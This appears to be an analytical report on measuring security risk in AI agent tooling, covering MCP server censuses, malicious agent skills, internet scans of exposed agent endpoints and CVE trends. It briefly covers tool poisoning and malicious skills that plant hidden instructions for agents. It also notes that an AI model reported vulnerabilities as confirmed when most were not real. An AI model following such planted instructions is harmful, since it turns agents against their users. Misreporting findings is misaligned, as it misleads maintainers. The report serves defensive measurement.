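|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
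| Token passthrough | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

Precision is high for weaknesses that a short piece of text can confirm, such as a missing version number, and low for those that depend on what the program later does with a value. Kraishan rates open network access, command injection and token passthrough as high severity, and the share of servers with at least one of these falls from 11.1% to about 7.6% after correction.

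The scanner also missed some flaws. Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real problem, a miss rate of 1.7%, which Kraishan calls small. But the census covered 248,817 files, so if the 120 were a fair sample, the scanner missed problems in about 4,100 files, compared with 4,719 findings in total. Two cases are too few for a good estimate (the plausible range is about 1,200 to 14,700 files), but the 7.6% could be well below the true figure. One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

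The scanner found no tool poisoning, whereas Kumar attributes a figure of 5.5% to Hasan and colleagues. Kraishan concludes that obvious poisoning affects at most 0.03% of servers, but that calculation uses all 14,353 servers, and the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. Using the smaller number raises the limit to only about 0.09%. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of which were demonstrations that researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. Both studies could have missed carefully disguised instructions.

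These studies cannot show whether servers are getting safer or more dangerous over time, because no two of them used the same scanner. The official registry doubles in size every two months, so the number of flawed servers in it would double at the same rate if the share of flawed servers stayed constant. Nobody has repeated a census to check whether that share has changed.

### Changes after a safety check

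A company that inspects a server before approving it checks only one version. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, in that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its meaning or destination changed. For most of these servers, only the wording of the description changed. More seriously, the remote addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

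The 40.6% excludes servers with a single version. Silent changes affected about 17% of all servers in the registry. Bharti followed all servers, including those that never published an update, and found that 75% did not change their registry entry in 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% changed something in their entry and 3.3% changed the description. New servers change most often, and the 5% of servers that change most account for 61% of all changes.

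Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the previously listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its text changes, plus regularly sweeping the whole registry. A weekly sweep would have required about 2,700 checks a day in July, and the number grows with the registry.

Even this would miss the most important changes. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a server's tools, or the descriptions the model receives, can change without any change to the server's entry. Users of local servers can protect themselves by installing one specific version and staying on it. Many don't, and Li and Gao point out that a common start command downloads the newest version every time it runs. The operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time. A client could compare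 the tool list with the approved one at each connection, but this would not detect code changes that leave the list the same.

Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance causes both. A company choosing between two servers may learn more from their records of silent changes than from their stars, which were only weakly related to safety.

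### Agent skills

A skill is a folder that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. It contains written instructions and often scripts that the agent can run. Developers began sharing skills for Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites two crawls of one skill marketplace, a month apart, that found 15,082 and then 73,193 skills. Taken at face value, that is a doubling time of about 13 days. Some marketplaces automatically index skills that they find on GitHub, so a jump like this can reflect a better crawler as well as new skills. By March 2026 another study had counted 238,180 distinct skills, but it covered three platforms and GitHub, so its total is not directly comparable with those two counts.

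Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary even more than those for servers. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a crawl of 42,447 skills in December 2025, of which 31,132 remained after filtering. *SkillProbe* (2026) gives the main result, which is that 26.1% contained at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns. About one in twenty showed signs of likely malicious intent. The researchers had to exclude 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed and warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them.

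A follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), examined how suspicious skills behave and confirmed far fewer as malicious. It found 157 in a snapshot of 98,380, or about one in 630. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity. The platforms removed all 157 after the researchers reported them, so a later census would have found fewer malicious skills even if attackers were still as interested.

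One group of attackers can supply a large share of the skills in a small marketplace. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, a marketplace used by the personal agent OpenClaw. That was about 20% of the marketplace, which implies a total of roughly 4,000 skills at the time. Kumar reports a higher count of 1,184 from Antiy, another security company. *SkillProbe* reports that ClawHub now scans skills after they are published, using a virus checker and an AI model that reads the code. A user can still install a malicious skill before the scan catches it.

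## Internet scans for exposed agent endpoints

Internet scans can find servers that no registry lists, including some that their owners don't know are reachable. Most of the companies that run these scans sell products for finding or protecting exposed systems, so they benefit from high counts.

### How a scanner recognises a service

A scanner connects to an address, sends a short message and compares the reply with those of known programs. An MCP server, for example, answers the protocol's opening message in a fixed format that few other programs would produce by accident. A scanner can often identify software with a web interface by its page title, and neither check requires it to run a tool.

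Sending the greeting to every web service on the internet would take a long time, so Bitsight, which rates companies' security, narrowed its scan. It knows of hundreds of millions of web endpoints but tested only those with some sign of MCP, such as "mcp" in the hostname, and tried three common paths on each (Cruz, *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*). The scan would have missed servers with ordinary names or unusual paths.

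Scans of public addresses miss some servers. Outsiders cannot reach servers on a company's private network, though an intruder who is already inside can use them. A tunnel also hides a server, because the operator's machine opens an outgoing connection to a relay company and visitors connect through the relay's address. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security found servers behind consumer tunnels among 15,465 listed MCP servers, so directories can reveal some endpoints that address scans miss.

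Many machines also host several services at one IP address and respond only to requests that name the right hostname. A scan that tries only IP addresses misses these services. In its April 2026 scan, Censys found that 4,823 of 12,520 MCP services (38.5%) could be reached only by hostname.

Honeypots, which are fake systems that researchers put online to watch attackers, inflate scan counts. Censys suspects that a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" was one, because it advertised production database settings and apparent API keys, none of which looked genuine. In August 2026, Censys (2026) also removed some hosts from its count of industrial control systems after deciding that they were probably not real devices.

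### Counts of MCP servers

Knostic, an AI security company, published an early count of MCP servers in July 2025. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports that the company ran more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,862 MCP servers. Knostic's researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. Because Knostic mapped servers that answered an unauthenticated initial request, servers that required a login were unlikely to be in the sample. The result therefore doesn't show that every MCP server lacked a login in 2025.

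Trend Micro, which now publishes this research as TrendAI, reported only 492 exposed servers in the same month. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reported a later count of 1,467, which FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* dates to between September and December 2025. If both scans used the same method, the number of exposed servers was doubling every five weeks to three months. But Trend Micro describes neither scan, so nobody outside the company can check whether the second was just more thorough. Bitsight, scanning around December, found roughly 1,000 servers that didn't require a login.

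*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies to measure its scanner's precision. The team collected 28,715 candidates from Shodan and FOFA, a similar Chinese search engine, and sent each one the MCP greeting. This left 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one false positive. Of the live servers, 40.55% had no login, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth, in which a user logs in and approves access. Because the total includes servers with a login, the number to compare with the other scans is the 3,233 without one. The study came out in May 2026, but a flaw it found on one of those servers has a 2025 CVE number, so some of the data probably dates from 2025.

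| Date | Source | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Goldberg | 1,862 | Servers matching Knostic's filters |
| July 2025 | TrendAI | 492 | Servers with no login and no encryption |
| September to December 2025 | TrendAI | 1,467 | Exposed servers, method not described |
| Around December 2025 | Cruz | about 1,000 | Servers without a login, from a list of likely candidates |
| 28 April 2026 | Censys | 12,520 | Services that answered without a login |
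| 6 May 2026 | Censys | over 21,000 | The same, eight days later |
| Published May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | Live servers, with or without a login |

The two Censys counts look like an explosion:

T = 8 × ln 2 ÷ ln(21,000/12,520) ≈ 11 days

However, Censys only started its MCP probe on 24 April, and it warned that the numbers would change as its scanners picked up more. The probe found about 3,100 services a day in its first four days and about 1,100 a day in the next eight. A new scanner produces this pattern as it works through servers that already existed. If the number of servers had been doubling every 11 days, daily additions would have risen. Padilla also cites a Censys search dated 1 May that returned about 21,000 results. If the date is right, the count rose by two-thirds in three days and then barely changed over the next five.

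If the number of servers had doubled every 11 days until it reached 12,520 in late April, there would have been only one server in early December 2025. By then, MCP was a year old and Knostic had already found 1,862 servers.

The counts from Knostic, Bitsight and Censys cannot be combined into a usable growth rate for exposed MCP servers, because each used a different method. Knostic filtered one search engine's records, Bitsight contacted a list of candidates, and Censys ran its own probe across the internet, so the differences between their counts reflect both growth and how many servers each method could reach. Comparing Knostic's 1,862 in July 2025 with Censys's 12,520 in April 2026 would imply a nearly sevenfold rise, or a doubling time of three to four months, but comparing Knostic with Bitsight in the same way would imply that the number fell by almost half in the second half of 2025.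 There were very probably more exposed MCP servers in 2026 than in 2025.

The most recent figure is from 2 December 2026. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no login. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found 40.55%, but the higher percentage does not show that security has worsened, because Aleinikov's data come from a directory. A directory covers servers that somebody chose to list, and some of them are meant to be open to everyone.

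A login does not make a server safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth (the match with Knostic's sample size is a coincidence) and found flaws in the login process of every server, 325 in total. Nearly all had problems with a feature that lets any client program register itself. But they had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, so the 119 were probably weaker than average.

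### What the exposed servers offer

Censys sorted the 12,520 services by matching patterns in the names of their tools. A few of its categories show how much the servers differ:

| What the tools offer | Services |
|---|---|
| Direct database queries | 1,056 |
| Control of the operating system | 687 |
| Market data and trading | 411 |
| News | 388 |
| Cloud management | 145 |
| Connected devices and smart homes | 74 |
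| Recipes and menus | 20 |
| Payments | 9 |

The trading services mostly read prices, but about 90 services advertised a tool whose name indicated that it could run any command. One server, apparently on a personal laptop, offered a full command shell and access to the clipboard. If the operators of those 90 services added a login, attackers would lose some of their best targets, but the total number of exposed services would fall by less than 1%.

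The total can also rise with little effect on risk. One family of 319 services had identical tools and differed mainly in the local area in each name, and a single IP address hosted 177 services. A few such operators could account for a month's apparent growth. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and home addresses.

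A better series would track each capability separately. It would need better classification than Censys had, because more than half of the services fit none of its categories, and some of those may also offer control of the machine. It would also need a way to tell working tools from dummy ones, since Censys never ran the tools.

### Padilla's tests of live servers

In July 2026, Padilla gathered up to 4,110 candidate addresses per run from eleven sources, including registries, package directories and scanning services. Over four runs, 640 distinct servers completed the MCP handshake. An automated framework then tested 414 of them for nine classes of weakness, running tools but leaving out tests that might have knocked a server offline. Padilla reviewed the strongest findings by hand and filed 68 flaws with GitHub. By publication, 19 were public and 49 were still under embargo.

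The 68 are much more reliable than the automated findings, which include possible command injection on 38 servers and possible tool poisoning on 47. Padilla has not measured how often the framework is wrong. However, one researcher did all the manual checking, and some of the evidence is indirect. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond to a request for an internal cloud address, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary failure. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but Padilla goes further and infers that cloud credentials were accessible, without having retrieved any. The 68 also can't be scaled up to the whole internet, because the 414 servers were those that Padilla could find and test, not a random sample.

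Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. Parts of the paper treat this as the share with no authentication, but servers can also use a fixed token or an API key. In the only run that recorded whether tools could be called without a credential, 106 of 464 servers (23%) allowed it. The 91.8% is also inflated because the study left out servers that rejected the greeting for lack of a login. Zhou and colleagues included such servers in their sample, and about 70% of the sample lacked OAuth.

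#### Did 41.6% of the servers really disappear?

Padilla's four runs took place three days apart:

| Run | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | not recorded | 72 | |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 4.0% |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 11.8% |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 7.2% |

Of the 464 servers in the third run, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the fourth. Padilla attributes this to churn, with developers putting servers up for a test and then taking them down. Churn surely explains some of this, since many servers run on hosting platforms where temporary copies are normal.

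Most of this apparent turnover looks like scan noise. If servers came and went this quickly, the fourth run should have found many new ones, but only 25 of its servers, or 8%, had not been in the third. If arrivals roughly balanced departures, real turnover was nearer 8% in three days, and the fourth run missed more than a third of the servers that were still running. A sharp fall in the number of servers could also explain the figures, but that would be strange a few days after the count had tripled.

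The tripling is suspicious because the list of candidates grew by only 13% between the second and third runs. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 servers, and the total of 640 distinct servers implies that at least 151 of those appeared in neither of the last two runs. Each run probably reached a different part of the population, since it is unlikely that most of the earlier servers vanished in the same week that the population tripled. The scanner gave up on a connection after ten seconds and limited its traffic to shared hosting platforms, and Padilla does not describe any retries. Retrying each missing server over several days would have shown which ones had shut down and which were only slow to respond.

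One result does suggest real churn. Only 9 of the 41 (22%) servers that Padilla rated critical went missing, compared with 43% of the others. Noise alone would have affected both groups equally, unless the critical servers ran on more reliable hosts. Padilla suggests that the critical servers persist because people depend on them.

#### The figure of 687

Padilla also reports 687 tools that offer shell access without a login, the same number of services that Censys had put in its system-control category three months earlier. Padilla's 687 are individual tools on 640 servers, while Censys's are whole services out of 12,520. Padilla credits Censys for the total of 21,000 servers but presents the 687 as an original count.

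The number is hard to square with the rest of Padilla's data. Padilla defines critical servers as those with unauthenticated shell access, and the three runs that recorded them found 17, 41 and 35. Even if these were all different servers, they would need about seven shell tools each to reach that number. The average service in Censys's scan offered 6.5 tools, data sources and prompts combined. The match with Censys's figure could be a coincidence, and neither publication shows whether Padilla borrowed it. Until Padilla publishes the list of tools, Censys's count of 687 services is safer to rely on, though those services only advertised control of the machine.

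### OpenClaw, one product with many counts

OpenClaw should be easier to count than MCP servers because it is a single product with a recognisable control panel. It went viral in the last week of January 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* recorded a rise from about 1,000 exposed panels to 21,639 in under a week. The surge was probably real and not an artefact of scanning having just begun, since the search used web page titles, which scanners collect routinely.

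After that the counts diverge. SecurityScorecard, another company that rates firms' security, published its count on 9 February. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) leads with the 28,663 IP addresses it found, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* leads with the 40,214 copies of the software running on them. CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's figure reached 135,000 later that month. CyberDesserts searched Censys's data on 31 March and found 63,070.

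During an interview at the RSAC security conference, also in March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys for OpenClaw. Claw Times reports that he got almost 500,000 results, compared with 230,000 a week earlier. In May, Shodan showed about 65,000 results and ZoomEye, a similar Chinese search engine, about 180,000.

Maor and CyberDesserts both used Censys data in the same month, but their results differ about eightfold, so the wording of a search can evidently matter more than the choice of scanner. CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had labelled as running OpenClaw, on four default ports, and had seen since the previous day. A search without these conditions would also count panels on other ports, pages that only mention the product, and machines that went offline weeks ago. Maor's exact search is unknown, so it is unclear which of these inflated the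 half-million count. Censys's own January search looked for page titles with the product's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and would have missed any panel whose title already said OpenClaw.

Server location may explain some of the gap between Shodan and ZoomEye. About half of the panels CyberDesserts found were on the Chinese clouds of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and Padilla notes that Western scanners cover some regions poorly. Tunnels hide other panels from all of these scanners. Many OpenClaw users reportedly connect through Cloudflare tunnels, but Censys found no reliable figure for how many.

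CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks as operators responded to warnings. But 63,070 is also almost three times Censys's January count, so the apparent trend depends on which earlier count is used, and neither comparison uses a constant method. Some operators probably did close their ports, but as CyberDesserts rightly notes, this only hides the agent from scanners and doesn't reduce what it can do on the machine.

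The scanners also disagree about how dangerous an exposed panel is. SecurityScorecard called 63% of deployments vulnerable and said attackers could take over 12,812 of them remotely (32% of its instances, or 45% of its addresses). Censys found that most panels required a token before a visitor could do anything. Censys also says OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, while SecurityScorecard says it listens on all network interfaces by default. If Censys is right, tens of thousands of people deliberately opened their agents to the internet. The default may also have changed between versions.

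### The series that can support a trend

The best evidence of growth comes from two counts of internet-facing AI systems that Censys made nine months apart. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found systems running 44 AI-related products. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) gives totals of 164,088 systems in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. That is a 63% increase, or a doubling time of about 13 months.

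An earlier version of the same series supports this rate. In its July preview, which used a different counting rule, Censys counted about 183,000 and then 294,000 addresses for 43 products. Those totals are about a tenth higher than the final ones, but the growth, 61%, is almost the same.

Thirteen months is much longer than the official MCP registry's two months, partly because the registry is still adding servers that already existed and partly because Censys's total includes older products that are growing more slowly.

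OpenClaw, a new product, accounts for about half of the total increase. Censys found more than 54,000 OpenClaw panels in July, and there can have been hardly any in October. Without them, the total would have grown by about 30%, a doubling time of about two years. The panels are real, so leaving them out would understate the growth of the attack surface, but a single viral product is a poor basis for predicting growth over the next nine months. If the July total includes MCP servers, which Censys could not detect before April, up to a fifth of the increase could come from the new MCP probe.

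The largest product in the total is n8n, with 113,926 servers, or 43%. It began as a tool for automating office workflows and now also connects AI models to other services. Some of those servers may never have run an agent, but they do store credentials for the systems they connect. Growth was faster in products more central to agent tooling. Over the nine months, exposed copies of Langflow rose by 169%, doubling in about six months, and those of LiteLLM rose by 97%, doubling in about nine.

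Industrial control systems are a rough comparison group. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares the 63% growth in exposed AI products with a 4% rise in exposed industrial systems. The contrast is stronger than it looks because the 4% covers a longer period, from 2024 to early 2026. A general improvement in Censys's scanning is therefore unlikely to explain the growth in AI products, though ordinary web software of a similar age would be a better comparison.

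Even Censys's own figures are comparable only if their definitions match. BriefGlance's *Censys Formalizes Elite Cyber Unit to Map Global Internet Threats* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Censys put the number of reachable hosts associated with self-hosted language models at 175,000. Excluding n8n and OpenClaw, the July total was only about 100,000 systems for all other products. It is more plausible that the March figure used a broader definition or added up hosts seen over a long period than that most of the model hosts disappeared within four months.

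## Vulnerability records for agent software

Counts of CVE records for MCP vary widely, even though CVE records should be easier to count than exposed servers because each has a number, a date and a named product. For 2025, one writer found no MCP records and a team at Trend Micro found 95. The counts for 2026 disagree almost as much. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

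### Counts of MCP records

CloudTweaks' *MCP Security* (2026) reports that researchers filed over 30 CVEs against MCP servers in January and February 2026. Dumbris's *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup* lists only nine for the whole first quarter.

Dumbris's list is easy to check because it gives a number and a product for each record, though two of the nine rest only on data from an advisory tracker. The list omits CVE-2025-6514, a critical flaw recorded in 2025 in mcp-remote, a program that several popular coding agents use to connect to servers. Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* reports that mcp-remote has more than 437,000 downloads a week. The omitted record contradicts Dumbris's claim that MCP had no CVEs in 2024 or 2025, which Dumbris uses to conclude that the rate is accelerating.

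He, Patel and Wang (2026), who work for Visa and the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched the CVE catalogue for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*. They found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026, and 108 remained after they removed duplicates and records marked as reserved or rejected. They then excluded 72 whose descriptions did not tie "MCP" to AI (the same letters also appear in chip packaging, Linux drivers and healthcare), 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 with incomplete or unconfirmed information. That left 24 records, so counting the raw search results would have given a total about five times as high.

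However, the figure of 24 is too low. It leaves out CVE-2025-6514 and a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing servers, although the paper mentions both.

Trend Micro's count is much higher. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues filtered 330,239 CVE records by keyword, had a language model check the results, and found 95 MCP records for 2025. They don't report the model's error rate, but their totals suggest some errors. They count 102 MCP records for 2018 to 2025, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven must either predate the protocol or come from January 2026, which the study meant to exclude.

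Ninety-five records a year is about eight a month. With a rule as broad as Trend Micro's, a count of 30 for the first two months of 2026 is plausible. Seven of the 24 records listed by He and colleagues have 2026 numbers, and only one of those seven is also on Dumbris's list. Together, those seven and Dumbris's list contain 15 different records. The list by He and colleagues stops a month earlier, which explains part of the mismatch, but such a small overlap suggests that both lists missed many records.

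Two other tallies cover longer periods. Pico (2026) counts more than 40 CVEs against MCP implementations between January and April. Patch Day Alert cites a catalogue of over 50 vulnerabilities in about 18 months. Its headline calls them CVEs, but not every known vulnerability has a CVE number.

| Source | Period | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | 95 | MCP records that a language model confirmed |
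| He and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | 24 | Servers, clients and development kits, checked by hand |
| CloudTweaks | January and February 2026 | over 30 | CVEs against MCP servers |
| Dumbris | January to March 2026 | 9 | Listed MCP records, two from tracker data only |
| Pico | January to April 2026 | more than 40 | CVEs against MCP implementations |
| Patch Day Alert | about 18 months | over 50 | Known vulnerabilities in a specialist catalogue |

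These counts can't be combined into a trend. Together, the CloudTweaks and Pico counts would imply about 30 records in January and February but only about ten in March and April. That slowdown is unlikely, because vulnerability reports for open-source software in general were multiplying at the time. Similarly, Trend Micro's 95 MCP records average about 24 a quarter, so treating Dumbris's nine as the next point in the series would imply a drop of more than half.

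A count of MCP vulnerabilities also depends on which software it includes. Of He and colleagues' 24 records, 11 concern servers, 8 concern clients and 5 concern software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build servers and clients. Counting only server vulnerabilities would omit more than half of these records.

Agent tooling includes more than MCP. Girnus and colleagues put 263 records from 2025 in a category for agentic AI and 756 in an overlapping category for language-model tools, which includes Langflow but also software that only runs models. If nearly everything in the first category is agent tooling, but only part of the second is, the total for 2025 is between about 260 and 1,100.

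### Flaws inherited from older software

Securin, a security company, found far more, with 6,802 different CVEs in a scan of 2,518 MCP server repositories, apparently from 2025. Most of the examples it gives are flaws in general-purpose software that the servers include. One of them, CVE-2010-4756, is 14 years older than MCP and appeared in 868 servers. It is in the GNU C library, a basic component of most Linux systems.

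An operator can use such a list to decide what to update, since an attacker may be able to reach an old library through a new server. But the list is a poor measure of how fast agent software is adding flaws. Any web application built on the same libraries would have the same CVEs, and a newly discovered flaw in a popular library would raise the total even if nobody wrote another MCP server.

Securin also reports nearly three CVEs per server, dividing 6,802 distinct CVEs by 2,518 servers. This understates the average, because the same CVE can appear in hundreds of servers. Four of Securin's examples account for 3,097 appearances, and each of the other 6,798 CVEs appeared at least once, so the average is at least 3.9 per server. There is also reason for caution about the rest of the scan, because Securin reports command injection in 70% of the repositories, whereas Kraishan's estimate for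 the official registry, corrected for scanner errors, was 0.18%.

### Counts by month

Measuring a growth rate requires dates, which are hard to get. For 20 of their 24 records, He and colleagues could find only the year of disclosure, and their software files such records under 1 January of that year. Their chart therefore shows 14 flaws in January 2025, which they explain, and another 7 in January 2026, which they call a clear burst. But at most 14 of the 20 year-only records can be in January 2025, so at least 6 of the 7 in January 2026 also have no known month, and the burst is mostly a product of the filing rule.

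The best monthly count covers only one product. The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) searches the CVE catalogue for the personal agent's current name, its two earlier names and the names of its package and marketplace. Anyone can repeat that search. By 11 March 2026, the tracker listed 81 records (a heading above the list gives 11, but the list itself is much longer). It dates 35 of them to February and 46 to March:

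| Publication date | OpenClaw records |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 February | 5 |
| 19 February | 23 |
| 21 February | 6 |
| 27 February | 1 |
| 5 March | 46 |

Two days account for 69 of the 81 records, including 46 on 5 March. Those 46 were published as a batch, so the dates show when records were published rather than when researchers found the flaws. OpenClaw's February total is also higher than CloudTweaks' approximate figure for all MCP servers over two months, so any tally of agent software will depend heavily on whether it includes OpenClaw.

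Many known OpenClaw flaws also had no CVE number. GitHub lets projects publish security advisories, but an advisory does not automatically become a CVE record. According to daily.dev's summary of *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026), VulnCheck tried to claim 170 OpenClaw advisories at once so that they could get CVE numbers. MITRE refused, calling this a misuse of the mechanism that numbering authorities use to coordinate their work. If MITRE had agreed, the number of OpenClaw CVE records could have more than doubled without anyone finding another flaw.

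Counting advisories avoids this problem, but GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of the advisories on its platform. A larger count would therefore include more entries that nobody outside the project had checked.

Radical Notion, an automated tracker, later counted 680 CVE records for OpenClaw in 2026. Its page for the main software package alone, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, lists 401. The larger count includes companion products such as a Windows program and the skill marketplace. Both counts are far above the 81 in March, but some of the increase comes from working through advisories that already existed.

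### One design fault or many flaws

Even if every date is accurate, counting vulnerabilities requires a rule for what qualifies as a flaw and who is responsible for it. A 2026 dispute between OX Security and Anthropic shows how much the count can depend on that rule.

The dispute concerns local servers, which a client starts by running a command from its configuration. According to Patch Day Alert's account of OX's disclosure, MCP's mechanism for starting them runs the command without checking it. If an application lets outsiders supply part of the configuration, they may be able to choose the command. OX saw this as one design fault affecting many projects, and the flaws it reported in those projects led to at least 14 CVEs. Anthropic called the behaviour expected, declined to change it and left developers to check their own inputs.

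Anthropic has a point, since a feature for starting programs has to accept commands, and the ones the user wants are hard to distinguish from the ones they don't. OX argues that thousands of developers must each remember the same check, and some of them won't. A safer default in the protocol's SDKs might prevent the mistake in many projects at once, though it could break servers that need unusual commands.

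OX sees one underlying flaw in MCP, while Anthropic sees only mistakes in applications that use it. The CVE catalogue has at least 14 records because each affected product can have its own. By contrast, the list by He and colleagues has one record for a weakness in MCP's TypeScript SDK to DNS rebinding, which lets a website reach a server on the visitor's own machine. The SDK originally left protection against this switched off, and projects built on it inherited the weakness. The maintainers treated this as a flaw in the SDK and switched the protection on. If Anthropic had accepted OX's argument, there might have been fewer records for the same amount of vulnerable software.

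OX observed about 7,000 publicly accessible servers and inferred that 200,000 vulnerable instances might exist. The smaller figure is plausible, given that Censys found 12,520 open MCP services in late April. Most of the 200,000 would have to be installations that internet scans can't see. Even the 7,000 servers aren't confirmed to be vulnerable, because a public address doesn't show that outsiders can change a server's start command.

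Some accounts also mention 150 million downloads of affected packages. One developer's automated build system can download the same package many times a day, so the download count is not the number of users or machines.

### The surge in all CVE records

Whatever rule a study chooses, it has to compare agent software with everything else, because 2026 was an extraordinary year for CVEs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the group's monthly figures, which rose from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August:

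T = 7 × ln 2 ÷ ln(10,740/5,045) ≈ 6.4 months

If records for agent frameworks had also doubled every six months or so, they would only have kept up with the average.

The pace probably increased again in the autumn. Greig cites a September report by CISA that counted more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026, and an expert projection of 96,000 for the full year. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If both totals were counted the same way, at least 13,000 records a month were added between the two counts, even if CISA's figure dates from the end of August.

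Better and more widespread searching for flaws seems to explain much of this increase. GitHub assigns CVE numbers for many open-source projects, and *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) found that by mid-May its CVE issuance was up 476% year over year. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability intelligence and benefits when companies feel overwhelmed by new flaws, but GitHub has confirmed the surge.

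GitHub's figures show that vulnerability reports on the platform quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of reporters and the number of projects they reported on both more than doubled. No reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the reports, and no project for more than about 7%. The rise therefore didn't come from a single reporter, unlike in 2008, when one researcher's method for finding symlink flaws distorted the statistics. OpenClaw, despite its hundreds of advisories, can't have produced more than a small part of the rise either.

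If reports quadrupled while the number of reporters more than doubled, the average reporter filed more reports than before, but less than twice as many. Widely available AI models would explain both the growth in reporters and the increase in reports per person.

Individual products such as Firefox provide clearer evidence. Chrome had 194 CVEs in all of 2025 and 378 by the middle of May 2026, a roughly fivefold rise in its monthly rate. Google, unlike Mozilla, hasn't said which tools it used, and Garrity only suspects that AI was involved.

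AI tools sometimes report flaws that are not real. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed five vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reported as confirmed and found that only one was real. Garrity also writes that VulnCheck's reporting service at first received a great many worthless AI-written submissions, and that the quality later improved. A rise in reports is therefore weaker evidence than a rise in accepted CVEs, though some accepted CVEs are also wrong.

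Search effort may not explain the whole surge. Developers may also be writing more software, or worse software, with AI's help. But that would mostly affect new code, and it can't explain the sudden jump in flaws found in Chrome and Firefox.

### Epoch AI's sample of 21 organisations

For a cleaner measure of the change after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the research group Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity CVEs reported by 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux, Mozilla and OpenSSL. In June, these organisations reported more than 3.5 times as many as in the busiest month before the announcement.

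Epoch AI restricted the sample to keep out noisy submissions from less reliable sources. The restriction also helps measure search effort, because most of these organisations have large products that existed long before 2026, so the amount of code they maintain could not have tripled in a few months. If their serious CVEs triple, the most likely reason is that more of the existing flaws are being found.

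The exact multiple has changed because databases add and revise severity scores after publication, which raised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to about 490. Epoch AI's later analysis puts June at around 1,550, just over three times the revised record, and July at around 2,500, about five times. Comparisons between recent and older months need caution because the recent counts may still rise as scoring catches up.

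Between January and July, serious CVEs from these 21 organisations rose by at least 2,000 a month, while Google's figures for all CVEs rose by 5,000 to 5,700 a month. If the two datasets are comparable, serious flaws disclosed by these established organisations made up more than a third of the overall increase.

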